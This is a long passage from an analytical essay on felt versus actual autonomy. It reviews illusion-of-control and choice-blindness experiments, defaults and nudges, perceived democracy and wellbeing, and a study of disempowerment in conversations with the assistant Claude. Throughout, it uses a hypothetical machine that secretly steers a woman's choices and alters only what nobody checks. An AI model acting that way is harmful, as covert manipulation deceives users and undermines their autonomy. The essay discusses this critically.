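Nguyen, McPhetres and Deci (2020), in *Beyond God and Government*, asked whether personal control still matters to people who find reassurance in religion or government. They used surveys of 490,579 people in 104 countries between 1981 and 2014. They measured personal control with the single question about freedom and control that Martela's 66-country study later used. People who felt more control reported better health, more happiness and higher life satisfaction, even after the researchers accounted for religious belief and trust in government.

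Trust in government was associated with wellbeing too, at every level of national wealth and inequality. Religious belief was associated with better health in wealthy economies but worse health in poor ones. So faith in an authority does not seem to make personal control unnecessary. But Nguyen and colleagues estimated the contribution of each separately, and did not test the "compensatory" claim that belief helps most among people with little control. People may also trust a government because it governs well, so part of the link with wellbeing may come from well-run hospitals rather than the comfort of trusting someone.

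Any comfort a person gets from believing that someone else is in control is different from feeling autonomous. A farmer who has lost his crop may be calmer because he believes God has a plan, without feeling that anything he did that year was his own choice. The belief makes his lack of control easier to bear, and it could do this whether or not anyone is in charge.

### Informed deference and dependence

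People can be better off when someone else makes a decision for them. Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) interviewed French and American parents whose newborn babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. In France the doctors had made the decision, and in the United States the parents had. As Iyengar recounts, the American parents expressed more guilt and anger, even up to a year later. Yet they all said no when the interviewers asked whether they would rather have left the decision to the doctors.

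Medicine, law and attitudes to death differ between the two countries, so something other than how the decision was made may have caused the difference in grief. If how it was made was the cause, the French parents benefited from an arrangement they had not chosen and that the American parents would have refused. A doctor who cared only about grief would then have a reason to overrule the American parents. Besides losing a child, those parents would have the decision taken from them against their will, which in SDT's terms is frustration of autonomy rather than willing deference.

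Deference is willing when the person endorses it, but people can endorse arrangements they know very little about, so their deference also needs to be informed. Suppose the daughter of the man with failing eyesight manages his money and reads him the bank statements every month, and he could ask the bank to take over if he became unhappy with her. His deference is informed because he knows that she makes the decisions and roughly how well she makes them, and he would withdraw his trust if she gave him cause.

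Five years later he has stopped listening to the statements, and he no longer knows which accounts he has or whom he would call. He is as willing as ever and feels just as free, so his answers to an SDT questionnaire might not change at all. But he has become dependent on his daughter. If she began spending the money on herself, he would go on trusting her, because he would have no way of finding out. The same can happen to someone who lets a chatbot make her decisions and gradually loses the ability to check them.

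None of these experiments distinguishes the two conditions, since a single puzzle is over before anyone can become dependent. Natsumi's deference was willing but not informed, because she was wrong about whose wishes she was following. Bao and Lam told the children at the end that nobody had telephoned their mothers, but don't report asking the children again how much they liked the puzzle. If the children who were close to their mothers had then liked it less, that would suggest they cared about what their mothers really wanted, and not only about the feeling of doing it.

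## Experiments in which people felt in control and were not

If people benefit from the feeling of control itself, a false belief that they have control should help them as much as a true one. In 1970 the psychologists James Geer, Gerald Davison and Robert Gatchel tested this by giving forty students a series of electric shocks and asking them to press a switch as soon as they felt each shock. The shocks lasted six seconds at first. Halfway through, the experimenters cut all of them to three seconds. They told half of the students that the shocks would now be shorter, and the other half that reacting fast enough would shorten them. Reaction speed had no effect on the shocks, but the second group had every reason to believe that they were shortening the shocks themselves.

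The deceived students showed weaker stress responses. Their skin conductance, which increases when people sweat under stress, rose less at the start of a shock and fluctuated less between shocks. Both groups received the same shocks, so the difference came from what the experimenters had told them. Geer and colleagues suggested that falsely believing one controls one's fate may be the next best thing to controlling it.

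This is good evidence that false perceived control can calm people for a few minutes, but weaker evidence about felt autonomy. All forty students pressed a switch because they were told to and would get shocks whatever they did. A student could believe that pressing fast helped and still wish he had never signed up. The deceived students also had a goal to concentrate on and could see each short shock as a success. Distraction or a feeling of competence could have calmed them as much as the belief in control.

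### The switch that hardly anyone pressed

At about the same time, David Glass and Jerome Singer studied the effects of loud noise. In Squash Magazine's retelling, students worked while a recording of a jet aircraft occasionally played next door. An assistant apologised for the noise, then told half the students that nothing could be done and the other half that they could press a switch if it really bothered them. Almost nobody pressed it, yet the students with the switch worked faster and made fewer mistakes. In other experiments by Glass and Singer, the difference appeared after the noise had stopped, when students who had been given a switch persisted longer at unsolvable puzzles and caught more errors in proofreading.

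This result differs from Geer's, although in both cases people benefited from control that they did not exercise. A student with a working switch could have stopped the noise if it had become unbearable, so she was right to feel safer even if she never used it. Geer's students only believed they had control, and such a belief can make people feel just as safe until they need the control and find that it doesn't work.

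Someone who never presses a switch cannot tell whether it works, so Glass and Singer's students would presumably have done just as well with a broken one. The results therefore do not show that real control adds any benefit beyond believing one has it. But the students benefited from having a working switch within reach, so the benefit does not depend on deceiving people.

People who can control a noise can usually also predict it better, which makes it hard to tell whether control or predictability helps them. Schulz's study of student visitors in a retirement home had the same problem. In *The effects of actual and potential stressor control*, Carr (1985) addressed it by giving people with and without control the same pattern of loud bursts and the same information about when to expect them. In one experiment, the people with control used it, and in another they had it but did not use it.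 In both, they showed less physical stress while waiting for the noise than the people without control. Carr found no reliable difference between the groups in how stressed they said they were, or in their responses once the noise began.

In *Effects of personal causation and perceived control*, Sherrod, Hage and colleagues (1977) compared control over starting a noise, stopping it, and both. They state their conclusion in the subtitle, "The more control, the better".

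### Choices that make no difference

By the late 1970s many psychologists believed that a false sense of control was easy to produce. Perlmuter and Monty, reviewing experiments with humans and animals, wrote that "the mere illusion of control" improves performance in many situations. The most influential evidence about choice came from Ellen Langer. In 1975, shortly before her nursing-home report, she found that people who had picked their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to part with it than people who had been handed one. Psychologists took this to mean that choosing makes people feel more likely to win, even when every ticket has the same chance. If so, anyone could easily simulate control by offering people options that make no difference.

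In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) expected to find that it does, but did not. They ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 people. In the first seven, participants either picked their own lottery numbers or colours or received random ones. Those who picked did not feel more likely to win and did not bet more. In two further experiments, people who chose among identical-looking chocolates did not expect to enjoy theirs more than people who got one at random. When the chocolates were real, those who chose did not enjoy eating them more either.

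To test whether the questions were too crude to detect an illusion of control, the researchers compared choices that could help with choices that could not. In one experiment, six lottery numbers either all had a 35% chance of winning or had chances ranging from 10% to 60%. In the other, people imagined receiving one of six chocolates, which were either labelled by flavour or unlabelled.

| | Participant chose | Participant did not choose |
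|---|---|---|
| Average bet, equal chances | $0.18 | $0.18 |
| Average bet, unequal chances | $0.25 | $0.20 |
| Expected satisfaction from 1 to 9, no labels | 6.37 | 6.19 |
| Expected satisfaction from 1 to 9, labels | 7.84 | 6.04 |

People expected more when choosing improved their odds of getting what they wanted, which shows that the questions worked. When choosing didn't improve their odds, the differences were small and could have been due to chance.

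In four later experiments, people who made a choice did seem to have an illusion of control. Participants each had one of several identical-looking boxes and estimated the percentage chance that theirs would win a bonus. With three boxes, the average estimate was 35.6% among people who had picked their box and 32.1% among those who had received one at random.

Klusowski and colleagues offer a different explanation, that people choose the option they already think is more likely to win. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30% of people have a hunch before the lottery begins that the middle box is lucky. They give it a 50% chance and each of the other two 25%, while everyone else gives every box 33.3%. If people can choose, those with the hunch take the middle box, so the average estimate for one's own box is 0.7 × 33.3 + 0.3 × 50 = 38.3%. If the boxes are handed out at random, those with the hunch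 get the middle box only a third of the time, and the average is 33.3%. Choosers' estimates are therefore five points higher on average, even though choosing did not change anyone's beliefs about the boxes.

The last two experiments tested this by asking some people to estimate the boxes' chances of winning before they had received one. About a third of them in one experiment, and a quarter in the other, already thought some boxes were more likely to win, although the instructions said the chances were equal. If choosing created an illusion, people who had just chosen should have given their favourite box a higher estimate than people who had not yet received a box. Their estimates were no higher. Choosers gave 38.4% and the others 39.9% in the first experiment, and 37.3% and 38.0% in the second.

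This is strong evidence against the idea that a plainly meaningless choice makes people optimistic. It does not contradict Geer's result, because Geer lied to his students about what their actions did, whereas Klusowski and colleagues generally gave people no reason to think that choosing would help. People may still become more optimistic if they are convincingly misled about what their choice does. If the labels on the chocolates had been false, for example, people would presumably have looked forward to their choice just as much until they tasted it.

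### Feeling in control without expecting to win

Expecting a good outcome is also different from feeling in control of it. Langlois, Cramer and Mohagen (2002), in *Isolating the Effects of Control, Choice, and Prediction*, asked students about control directly. The students expected to do a tedious task, such as proofreading medical manuscripts, for either two minutes or twenty, depending on which of two sealed envelopes they got. They knew from a sign whether the envelopes held the same time or different ones. Some picked an envelope themselves, and for others the experimenter chose one by flipping a coin or using a spinner.

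In both experiments, one with 63 students and one with 244, those who picked between envelopes with different times felt more control and more responsibility than the other students. Picking between envelopes with the same time did not significantly raise either feeling. In the second experiment, the researchers also tested whether students with this pointless choice felt the same as those with no choice. The two groups felt equally helpless, but the result for felt control was inconclusive, so a pointless choice may still increase it a little.

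The students who felt most in control did not know which envelope held the shorter time. A student's choice of envelope determined how long she would work, but only in the way that drawing a straw determines who loses. Her influence was real, but it fell well short of autonomy because she had no reason to prefer either envelope and so could not use the choice to get what she wanted.

People picking a box in Klusowski's experiments were in much the same position, and choosing did not make them more confident of winning. A blind choice may give people a sense of control without making them expect a better result. If so, the 17 experiments do not rule out an easy way to make people feel in control, because they mainly measured what people expected to get.

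### The photograph they had not chosen

Geer's students believed something false because someone they had reason to trust told them it was true. People can also fail to notice interference right in front of them. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman they found more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

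Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) when they happened. Including later claims to have noticed something raised the total to no more than 26%. Participants did not catch more swaps when the two faces looked less alike. They caught slightly more when they had unlimited time to decide, but still missed most. The researchers call this choice blindness.

Participants also explained choices they had not made. Some praised a feature that only the substituted woman had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only the photograph they had chosen. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found the ones that did as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest.

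The participants made a real choice, the experimenter overrode it, and most of them accepted the result as their own. This makes it harder to argue that people would sense the difference between real and simulated autonomy. It doesn't refute Ryan and Deci's view that people can sense when they are the origin of their actions, because the participants did the pointing themselves. They didn't notice that something else had determined the outcome.

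The choice also mattered very little to the participants, who had no further use for the photograph. A woman would notice at once if a stranger took her husband's place. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps if they had been asked to look for them.

*Don't Always Prefer My Chosen Objects* reports experiments in which people who falsely believed they had chosen an object found it more attractive than objects they thought someone else had chosen. The effect was larger among people who generally felt autonomous, and among those who had just written about a time when they felt that way. A strong sense of autonomy may therefore make people more susceptible to a false belief that they chose something. But liking an object slightly more is weak evidence of greater wellbeing.

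### Nudges and defaults

Companies and governments also influence choices without faking the outcome. Psychologists and economists call such influence a nudge if it steers people toward a particular choice while keeping every option available at about the same cost. A common nudge is the default, an option that applies unless the person changes it. In *Autonomy in consumer choice*, Wertenbroch, Schrift and Alba (2020) distinguish consumers' actual autonomy from their perceived autonomy, and ask how resilient the perception is as markets become more automated. If nudges reduce actual autonomy and people still feel as free as before, perceived autonomy is very resilient.

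Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021), in *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, asked people taking an online survey whether they would do a version that took five minutes longer for no extra pay. For some, the longer version was already ticked. In a study of 454 people, this raised the share who agreed from 45% to 61%. Participants then rated statements such as "I feel that my choice is definitely an expression of myself", adapted from an SDT scale. People with the pre-ticked box felt as autonomous as those without it.

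Another study, with 1,322 people, compared how autonomous people felt with how autonomous they expected to feel. Some only imagined being asked to do the longer survey. Those who also read an explanation of the default and how it works expected to feel less autonomous (an average of 3.69 out of 5) than those who imagined a neutral question (3.90). People who actually faced the default reported no loss of autonomy, even when they read the explanation before choosing.

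The researchers could easily have missed a drop in how autonomous people felt among those the default steered, so people who worry about nudges in theory may still mind them in practice. Most people in a nudged group would have made the same choice anyway. In the study of 454 people, the default changed the decisions of about 16 in every 100. If those 16 felt half a point less autonomous and nobody else did, the group's average would fall by only 0.08 points. With some 150 people per group, chance alone would often produce a difference of about that size.

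The result for explained nudges has a similar weakness. In the larger study, the default had no reliable effect on people's choices, with or without the explanation. Among people who remembered how the question had looked, the default worked only when it was unexplained. The default had therefore not changed the choices of most people who read the explanation and felt no less free, so we cannot tell from their answers how people react when they learn that someone has successfully steered them.

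*Are defaults supportive of autonomy?* (Arvanitis, Kalliris and Kaminiotis, 2019) reports a different result from 139 psychology students at the University of Crete. The students believed they were helping the European Union evaluate health insurance programmes for postgraduates. They chose from either three or nine programmes, and some were told that the EU had already selected one as the default. With three programmes, the default lowered students' sense that the choice originated with them from 6.16 to 5.06 on a seven-point scale. With nine, it made no difference, perhaps because students welcomed help with so many options.

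The number of options does not explain why the two teams disagree. Wachner's participants had only two, so on Arvanitis and colleagues' account the default should have made them feel less autonomous. Openness does not explain the disagreement either, because some of Wachner's participants also knew about the default.

The questions may explain more. In Crete, the default lowered students' scores on statements about where their choice had come from, such as "I feel the selection I made is a product of my own thoughts". It had no significant effect on whether they felt they had a choice and were acting willingly, or on how competent and energetic they felt. Those results agree with Wachner's. A student who follows the EU's recommendation can truthfully say the idea was not entirely hers and still be happy to follow it. Her lower score would then reflect a real influence on her choice, and needn't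 mean she feels any worse.

The Crete result is less certain than Wachner's, because it comes from about 35 students per group and appeared on only one of six measures. Arvanitis and colleagues also found that students who felt more like the origin of their choice reported more energy. But the default did not change how energetic the students felt, so this link is only a correlation.

### From a few minutes to a whole life

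None of these experiments lasted long enough to change how well anyone's life was going. Geer measured sweating during shocks, Wachner offered people five more minutes of a survey, and the Crete students chose insurance they would never receive. More recent work on perceived control covers periods almost as short. In *Sense of control buffers against stress* (2025), people tried to stop a spinning wheel in the right place, and the researchers made this easier or harder by varying the wheel's size and speed. A stronger sense of control gave people some protection against stress afterwards. A reviewer pointed out that the stress came on the same day, so the study does not show whether the protection lasts.

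A longer deception would also give people more chances to notice. If someone has a 13% chance of noticing each interference, independently of the others, the chance of missing all of *n* interferences is 0.87ⁿ, or about 50% for five and 6% for twenty. Johansson's team had earlier run a computer version with five swapped faces per person, and 13 of the 22 participants noticed at least one. Secretly altering three outcomes a day would add up to 10,000 in about nine years. For a 90% chance that the person notices none of them, the chance of noticing each one would have to be about one in 95,000. A capable machine might do far better than a card trick by altering only what nobody checks, but the experiments don't show how much better.

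People also test the control they think they have. If a student in Geer's experiment had pressed slowly to see what would happen, he would have found that the shock still lasted three seconds. To keep him convinced, the experimenters would have had to make slow presses lead to longer shocks, which would have given him real control. The more thoroughly people can test whether their actions matter, the closer a deceiver has to come to giving them real control.

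That protection works for perceived control but much less well for felt autonomy. A deceiver who steers what people want, or which options they see, can let every action have the effect they expect. If the woman with the machine tested her control, every job she applied for would exist and every friend she phoned would answer, but she could not easily check why those jobs and friends had come to mind. Defaults are therefore a closer model of her situation than false control over shocks, even though a pre-ticked box is a tiny influence compared with the machine.

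### When people find out

Hardly any of this research follows people after they learn the truth. Experimenters usually explain the deception at the end, mainly because ethics requires it. Before doing so, Johansson and colleagues asked participants who had noticed nothing whether they would notice a swapped photograph in a hypothetical experiment like the one they had just completed, and 84% said they would, even though they had just missed such a swap. When the researchers then explained the deception, many participants were surprised and some could not believe it.

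In a well-known 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave people false scores on a task that involved telling real suicide notes from fake ones, then revealed that they had decided the scores in advance. People who had received high scores still rated their ability more highly than those who had received low ones. This suggests that a false sense of competence can survive disclosure, at least for a short time. It doesn't follow that a false sense of autonomy would. Someone who learns that her score was fake can still think she is good at the task, but she can hardly go on thinking that nobody steered her after seeing evidence that somebody did.

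Discovering one deception may also make people doubt other things. Johansson and colleagues noticed that participants became suspicious as soon as they caught a swap, and began to watch more closely. In the computer version with five swaps, people detected 32% of them overall, but only 20% if the count stops at each person's first detection. Their suspicion was justified and did them no harm, since they were only looking at photographs. If the woman with the machine found a record that it had prompted one of her friend's phone calls, she would have reason to wonder about every other call from that friend, including the unprompted ones.

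## Democracy as measured and democracy as perceived

The deceptions in those experiments lasted minutes. Countries allow a longer comparison, because some governments leave people much freer than others for decades, and citizens do not always see their government as outside experts do. In *The Impact of Democracy on People's Well-Being through Enhanced Autonomy*, Waterschoot and Ryan (2026) compared experts' democracy scores with citizens' own impressions and asked how each relates to felt autonomy and wellbeing. They conclude that the experience of living in a democracy matters more for autonomy and mental health than objective conditions do. If so, a government might seem able to give people most of the psychological benefit of democracy just by convincing them they have it.

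A democracy score rates a country's elections, civil liberties and government. It does not measure actual autonomy, since a woman in a country with a perfect score may still have a husband who controls her money. But it does describe people's circumstances rather than their feelings, and most research on felt autonomy does not measure circumstances at all.

### Three surveys

Waterschoot and Ryan reanalysed three existing surveys, which asked somewhat different questions.

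| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54,673 | 36,831 | 111,909 |
| Countries | 28 | 33 | 92 (57 for change over time) |
| Experts' democracy score | No | Yes | Yes |
| Perceived democracy | How democratic the country is | Satisfaction with the way democracy works | How democratic the country is |
| Felt autonomy | Making time for things one wants to do; freedom to decide how to live | Freedom to decide how to live; a daily life filled with interesting things | Freedom of choice and control over one's life |

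The first study compared people within each country, who live under the same institutions. In every country, those who considered their country more democratic reported more autonomy, happiness and life satisfaction. The other two studies added the Democracy Index, a score that the Economist Intelligence Unit compiles from expert assessments and other sources.

All three studies measured perceived democracy with a single question. The second study's question is the least suitable, because a Swede can think her country is fully democratic and still be angry at how its parliament behaves. Waterschoot and Ryan asked 535 Americans both versions, and the answers correlated at 0.65, so the questions overlap but are not interchangeable.

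### What happened when perception entered the model

The second study used mediation analysis, which separates direct from indirect links, as Payne and Schimmack's model did. Waterschoot and Ryan first estimated how closely a country's democracy score goes with, say, its citizens' felt autonomy. They then added perceived democracy to the model, which in effect compares countries whose citizens are equally satisfied with their democracy. If the score matters only because it affects what people perceive, no link should remain. These are the standardised coefficients:

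| Outcome | Link with democracy score | Link after adding perceived democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Felt autonomy | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Happiness | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Vitality | 0.62 | 0.16 (not significant) |
| Ill-being | −0.76 | −0.09 (not significant) |

Perception accounted for nearly all of the link with ill-being, but about a third of the link with autonomy remained, as did nearly half of the links with happiness and life satisfaction. Waterschoot and Ryan accept that institutions may affect autonomy in ways their measure of perception does not capture.

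Petrova (2026) writes in a news report on the study, *Living in a democracy is linked to better mental health*, that official scores were related to wellbeing only when citizens perceived their government as democratic. The mediation analysis did not test this claim. To do so, researchers would have to check whether the link disappears in countries where people think poorly of their democracy.

The study's own correlations also cast doubt on the size of the drops. Across the 33 countries, felt autonomy correlated at 0.71 with the experts' score but at only 0.53 with satisfaction with democracy, and the score and satisfaction correlated at 0.53 with each other. From these three figures alone, the link between score and autonomy at a given level of satisfaction would be

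(0.71 − 0.53 × 0.53) / (1 − 0.53²) ≈ 0.60

The same calculation gives 0.21 for satisfaction. On these figures, adding perception hardly weakens the link with the score, and the experts' score is a better predictor of how free people feel than satisfaction with democracy is. Waterschoot and Ryan's model is more elaborate, partly because it treats survey answers as imperfect signs of an underlying feeling, so the results may not match exactly. But they don't explain why the gap is so large.

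The worldwide data in the third study fit their conclusion better. Autonomy correlated at 0.52 with perceived democracy and 0.33 with the score, and the calculation gives 0.46 for perception and 0.15 for the score. The relative importance of perception and conditions may therefore depend on which countries researchers include, or on whether they ask how democratic a country is or how satisfied people are with it.

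The third study also examined 57 countries that had taken part at least twice, with different respondents each time. When a country's score rose, its people tended to see it as slightly more democratic (a correlation of 0.14), but the score's correlation with felt autonomy was only 0.02 and with happiness zero. In the full model, the score's indirect effects on wellbeing were between 0.01 and 0.02. The effect on life satisfaction, for example, was 0.02, the product of the link from score to perception (0.13) and the link from perception to life satisfaction (0.15). In such a large survey, effects this small can be statistically significant without making a noticeable difference to anyone's life. They may be so small because political systems seldom change much in ten or fifteen years. Still, studying change within countries is the best check on whether lasting differences between rich democracies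 and poor autocracies explain the results, and it gives very little support to the idea that democracy itself raises wellbeing.

### Why perceptions have an advantage

Perceived democracy could outperform the experts' score even if feeling that one lives in a democracy benefited no one. One reason is that the same people rated their country, their freedom and their lives in the same interview, so mood and halo bias can link all three ratings without affecting the experts' score. In the second study, individuals' satisfaction with democracy correlated at 0.32 with life satisfaction but at only 0.18 with autonomy, as one would expect if the question partly measured a general tendency to be satisfied.

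Overlapping questions are a problem here too. The second study's measure of autonomy included the statement "My daily life has been filled with things that interest me", which comes from a World Health Organization wellbeing questionnaire that also supplied statements for the study's measure of vitality. In the first study, the standardised coefficient between autonomy and happiness averaged 0.86. If the measures of autonomy and happiness capture nearly the same thing, adding autonomy to the model will appear to explain almost any other variable's link with happiness, whatever the real cause.

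Citizens may also know things about their freedom that experts don't. An index gives a whole country one score, but a judge's daughter and an immigrant whom the police stop every week get very different treatment under the same constitution. If the immigrant calls the country undemocratic, her answer may be a more accurate measure of her own circumstances than the country's score. Her perception would then predict her wellbeing better because it contains more information about her actual freedom.

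Waterschoot and Ryan did not preregister any of the studies, so readers cannot tell which questions and models they chose before seeing the data. They state that causation could run in both directions, since people who feel little autonomy may be more willing to accept a controlling government.

### Real causes and accurate perceptions

Even a perfect mediation result would not show that a false perception works as well as a true one. Suppose researchers ask a thousand people how much money they think they have and how worried they are, and then look up their bank balances. People's beliefs would probably account for almost the whole link between savings and worry, because money can't reassure someone who doesn't know she has it. It wouldn't follow that a forged bank statement is as good as money, since the forgery would calm her only until the rent was due. Nearly everyone in such a survey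 has roughly correct beliefs, so the researchers would learn how real money reassures people but almost nothing about the effect of forgeries.

Democracy could work in the same way. A fair court may make people feel freer because they have seen it rule against a minister or give a neighbour her land back. According to self-determination theory, the court would affect people through what it means to them, as rewards do. But if the court affects people through their perception of it, that is no reason to think the court matters less than the perception it caused.

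In the second study, the correlation between score and perception was 0.53, which is large by the usual benchmarks, so many of the people who felt that they lived in a democracy did live in one. To find out whether a mistaken impression does as much good as an accurate one, researchers would have to study people who feel that they live in a democracy but do not.

### People who overrate their democracy

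Kruse, Ravlik and Welzel (2017), in *The Legitimacy Puzzle*, compared how democratically about 93,000 people in 75 countries thought their country was governed with an expert-based score. They put both on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the score from the rating. The Vietnamese overrated their democracy by 0.55 on average, and people in China, Rwanda and Kazakhstan by about 0.40. The British underrated theirs by 0.45, and Finns and Canadians by about 0.40. Part of this is arithmetic, because nobody can overrate a country that already has the top score. But the correlation between countries' average ratings and their scores was only 0.42, so the limits of the scale don't fully explain the mismatch.

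If only perception mattered, Vietnamese people who consider their country democratic should be doing as well as Norwegians who are equally convinced that theirs is and have the same income and health. Neither research team made this comparison.

The comparison would also be less informative than it sounds, because people who overrate their democracy may still have the facts right. Kruse and colleagues point out that people in undemocratic countries mostly recognise unfair elections and are willing to report them. Their judgements of election fairness correlated at only 0.20 with how democratic they rated their country. Kruse and colleagues think that people who overrate their democracy expect less of a government before they call it democratic. They also consider whether fear makes people give the approved answer, but their data cannot separate fear from low expectations.

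A Vietnamese citizen who knows how her leaders got their jobs and still calls the system democratic is not deceived in the way the woman with the machine is. Someone who believes a censored newspaper is free to print anything is closer to being deceived in that way. Hadarics (2025), in *Democratic Backsliding Based on Illusions*, found that people with authoritarian attitudes tend to see their country's media as freer, especially where the media are less free. Brunkert, in *Overselling democracy–claiming legitimacy*, argues that undemocratic governments deliberately oversell their democracy because the word makes their rule seem legitimate. If this makes people feel freer, it is simulated autonomy on a national scale, but researchers would first have to show that it does.

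### Feeling freer while democracy declines

Each year the polling company Gallup asks people around the world whether they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. Its *People Worldwide More Satisfied With Their Freedom in Life* (2026) reports that in the median country, 71% were satisfied in 2006 and 82% in 2025. Political freedom declined over the same period. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that the share of the world's population living in countries Freedom House rates as free fell from 46% to 21%.

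The contrast is smaller than these figures suggest. Gallup's median counts every country equally, while Freedom House's percentages give more weight to populous countries. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives both kinds of average for its own democracy score. The population-weighted world average has fallen 30% from its 2003 peak, but the average country's score has fallen only 10% from its 2012 peak. The 10% fall is the fairer comparison with Gallup's median.

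Individual countries show how loosely satisfaction with freedom and democracy are connected.

| Country | Change in share satisfied with their freedom, 2006–2025 | Direction of democracy by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Serbia | +38 points | Declining since 2009 |
| Montenegro | +37 points | Improving |
| Georgia | +34 points | Declining; no longer a democracy |
| Greece | −22 points | Declining since 2019 |
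| United States | −16 points | Declining since 2023 |
| United Kingdom | −13 points | Declining since 2020 |

In Serbia, people became much more satisfied with their freedom while democracy deteriorated badly. They may have gained other kinds of freedom rather than got used to having less. Gallup's question is about personal life, not politics, and Gallup finds that the answers are closely related to how people are coping on their household income. A Serb who can now afford to change jobs has more choices than she had in 2006, whoever controls the courts. Citizens of all seven countries with the largest gains in satisfaction, including Serbia, Kosovo, Albania, Bosnia and Moldova, also gained the right to visit most of the European Union without a visa between 2009 and 2024, which scores for a country's own elections and courts don't measure.

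Economic hardship may also explain some of the declines. Greece went through a long economic crisis well before its democracy score began to fall, and only 48% of Greeks are now satisfied with their freedom.

In Vietnam, Cambodia, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, more than 90% of people say they are satisfied, although these countries score very low on political freedom. Gallup suggests that some respondents there may feel pressure to say so.

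### Whether people adapt to having less freedom

People adapt to a loss of freedom if their wellbeing falls when they lose it and then recovers without the freedom returning. This differs from contentment, in which people never minded the loss because they did not need what they lost. Adapted and contented people can give the same cheerful answers ten years later. Philosophers ask whether satisfaction reached by giving up hope should count toward a person's wellbeing, but how often people become satisfied this way is an empirical question.

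Prati (2024), in *Impact of Episodes of Regime Transformation on Subjective Well-Being*, examined 22 changes from democracy to autocracy and 18 in the other direction between 2005 and 2021, and compared them with countries that had no such change. The changes had no clear effect on how people evaluated their lives or on their good and bad feelings. If people had adapted, their wellbeing would have fallen and then recovered, but there was no initial fall.

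However, the estimates are imprecise. Five years after a country became an autocracy, people rated their lives 0.03 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.51 points lower to 0.45 higher. Prati's conclusion that regime change had no causal effect is therefore too strong. Democracies also usually weaken for years before experts reclassify them as autocracies, so people may have suffered and adjusted before the year Prati uses as the date of the change.

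An American survey comes closer to showing a dip and a recovery. PsyPost reports that Democrats' life satisfaction fell early in a five-week study conducted during democratic backsliding, then rose again. The researcher suggests that people adapt to political stress more than one might expect. But most of these Democrats could presumably do the same things in the fifth week as in the first, so they may have been recovering from bad news, which is easier than adapting to a restriction on daily life.

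Afghan women have lived under restrictions of that kind, and they have not adapted. Gallup found that the share satisfied with their freedom fell from 66% to 31% in the decade before 2019, during war and political turmoil. *Afghans See Women Treated Worse After a Year Under Taliban* (Nusratty and Ray) reports that it was 29% a year after the Taliban returned to power. *Freedom Fades, Suffering Remains for Women in Afghanistan* (Nusratty and Ray, 2023) reports a record low of 11% in 2023. The Taliban were still adding restrictions during those years, so women might yet adapt if the restrictions stopped growing. But the results do show that people under a repressive government will sometimes tell an interviewer how unfree they feel, which makes it harder to attribute all the positive answers elsewhere to fear.

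Memories of dictatorship in Europe are more favourable. *Living to tell the tale* covers older people in fourteen countries that had long periods of authoritarian rule. Leaving aside the first decade after the Second World War, they were at least as likely to place the happiest time of their lives under dictatorship as under democracy. They were also younger then, but the researchers compared them with people from long-standing democracies, which should remove some of the effect of nostalgia for youth. Even so, someone who remembers 1975 as happy may have adapted to the dictatorship, supported it, or been too busy with a new baby to think about it.

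To tell adaptation from contentment, researchers would need to follow the same people from before they lost a freedom until years afterwards. If people adapted, their ratings would fall and then recover, whereas if they were content, their ratings would stay about the same. Researchers would also need to know whether people had changed what they mean by "free". One way to find out is to have everyone rate the same fictional person. In 2004 the political scientist Gary King and colleagues reported that people in China claimed more say in their government than people in Mexico did. But the Chinese respondents also rated fictional citizens as having more say, and when the researchers corrected for this, the order reversed.

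Researchers can test for fear by giving people a list of statements and asking only how many they agree with. They add the sensitive statement to some people's lists, chosen at random, and the difference in the average count shows how many people agree with it without anyone having to admit it. It would also help to measure things other than what people say about their freedom, such as how well they sleep, how much they drink and how many try to emigrate. If Serbs reported more freedom but slept worse and left in growing numbers, contentment would be a poor explanation for their answers.

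A further test is to offer the freedom back. People who never needed it should make little use of it, while people who had adapted to its absence should take it up and be reluctant to lose it again. This test is not conclusive either, because people may have forgotten how to use the freedom or may not believe that the offer will last.

All of these methods depend on people eventually noticing the loss. The woman whose machine steers her has not noticed it, so her satisfaction would not change after the machine arrived, and researchers tracking her would record her as content.

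## People who hand decisions to AI assistants

Unlike the woman with the machine, people who use AI assistants ask for help, sometimes with a spreadsheet and sometimes with judging their own marriage. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that such requests can reduce people's autonomy. They analysed about 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

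### What counts as disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. By values they mean lasting principles, not passing preferences. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or press her into putting economic needs above the environment when that isn't what she believes. Or she could be short of time and ask it to write her public comment, which then fails to express her position.

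This definition is close to actual autonomy, but it also counts honest mistakes that nobody steered a person into, and it mostly leaves out skills. According to Sharma and colleagues, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS is disempowered only if she needed the skill to see the world accurately or act on her values. They also don't object to deference itself. The man who stopped listening to his bank statements might not count as disempowered until his daughter began spending his money on herself.

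### Potential and actual harm

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as most requests for technical help. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of disempowerment and summarised groups of similar conversations.

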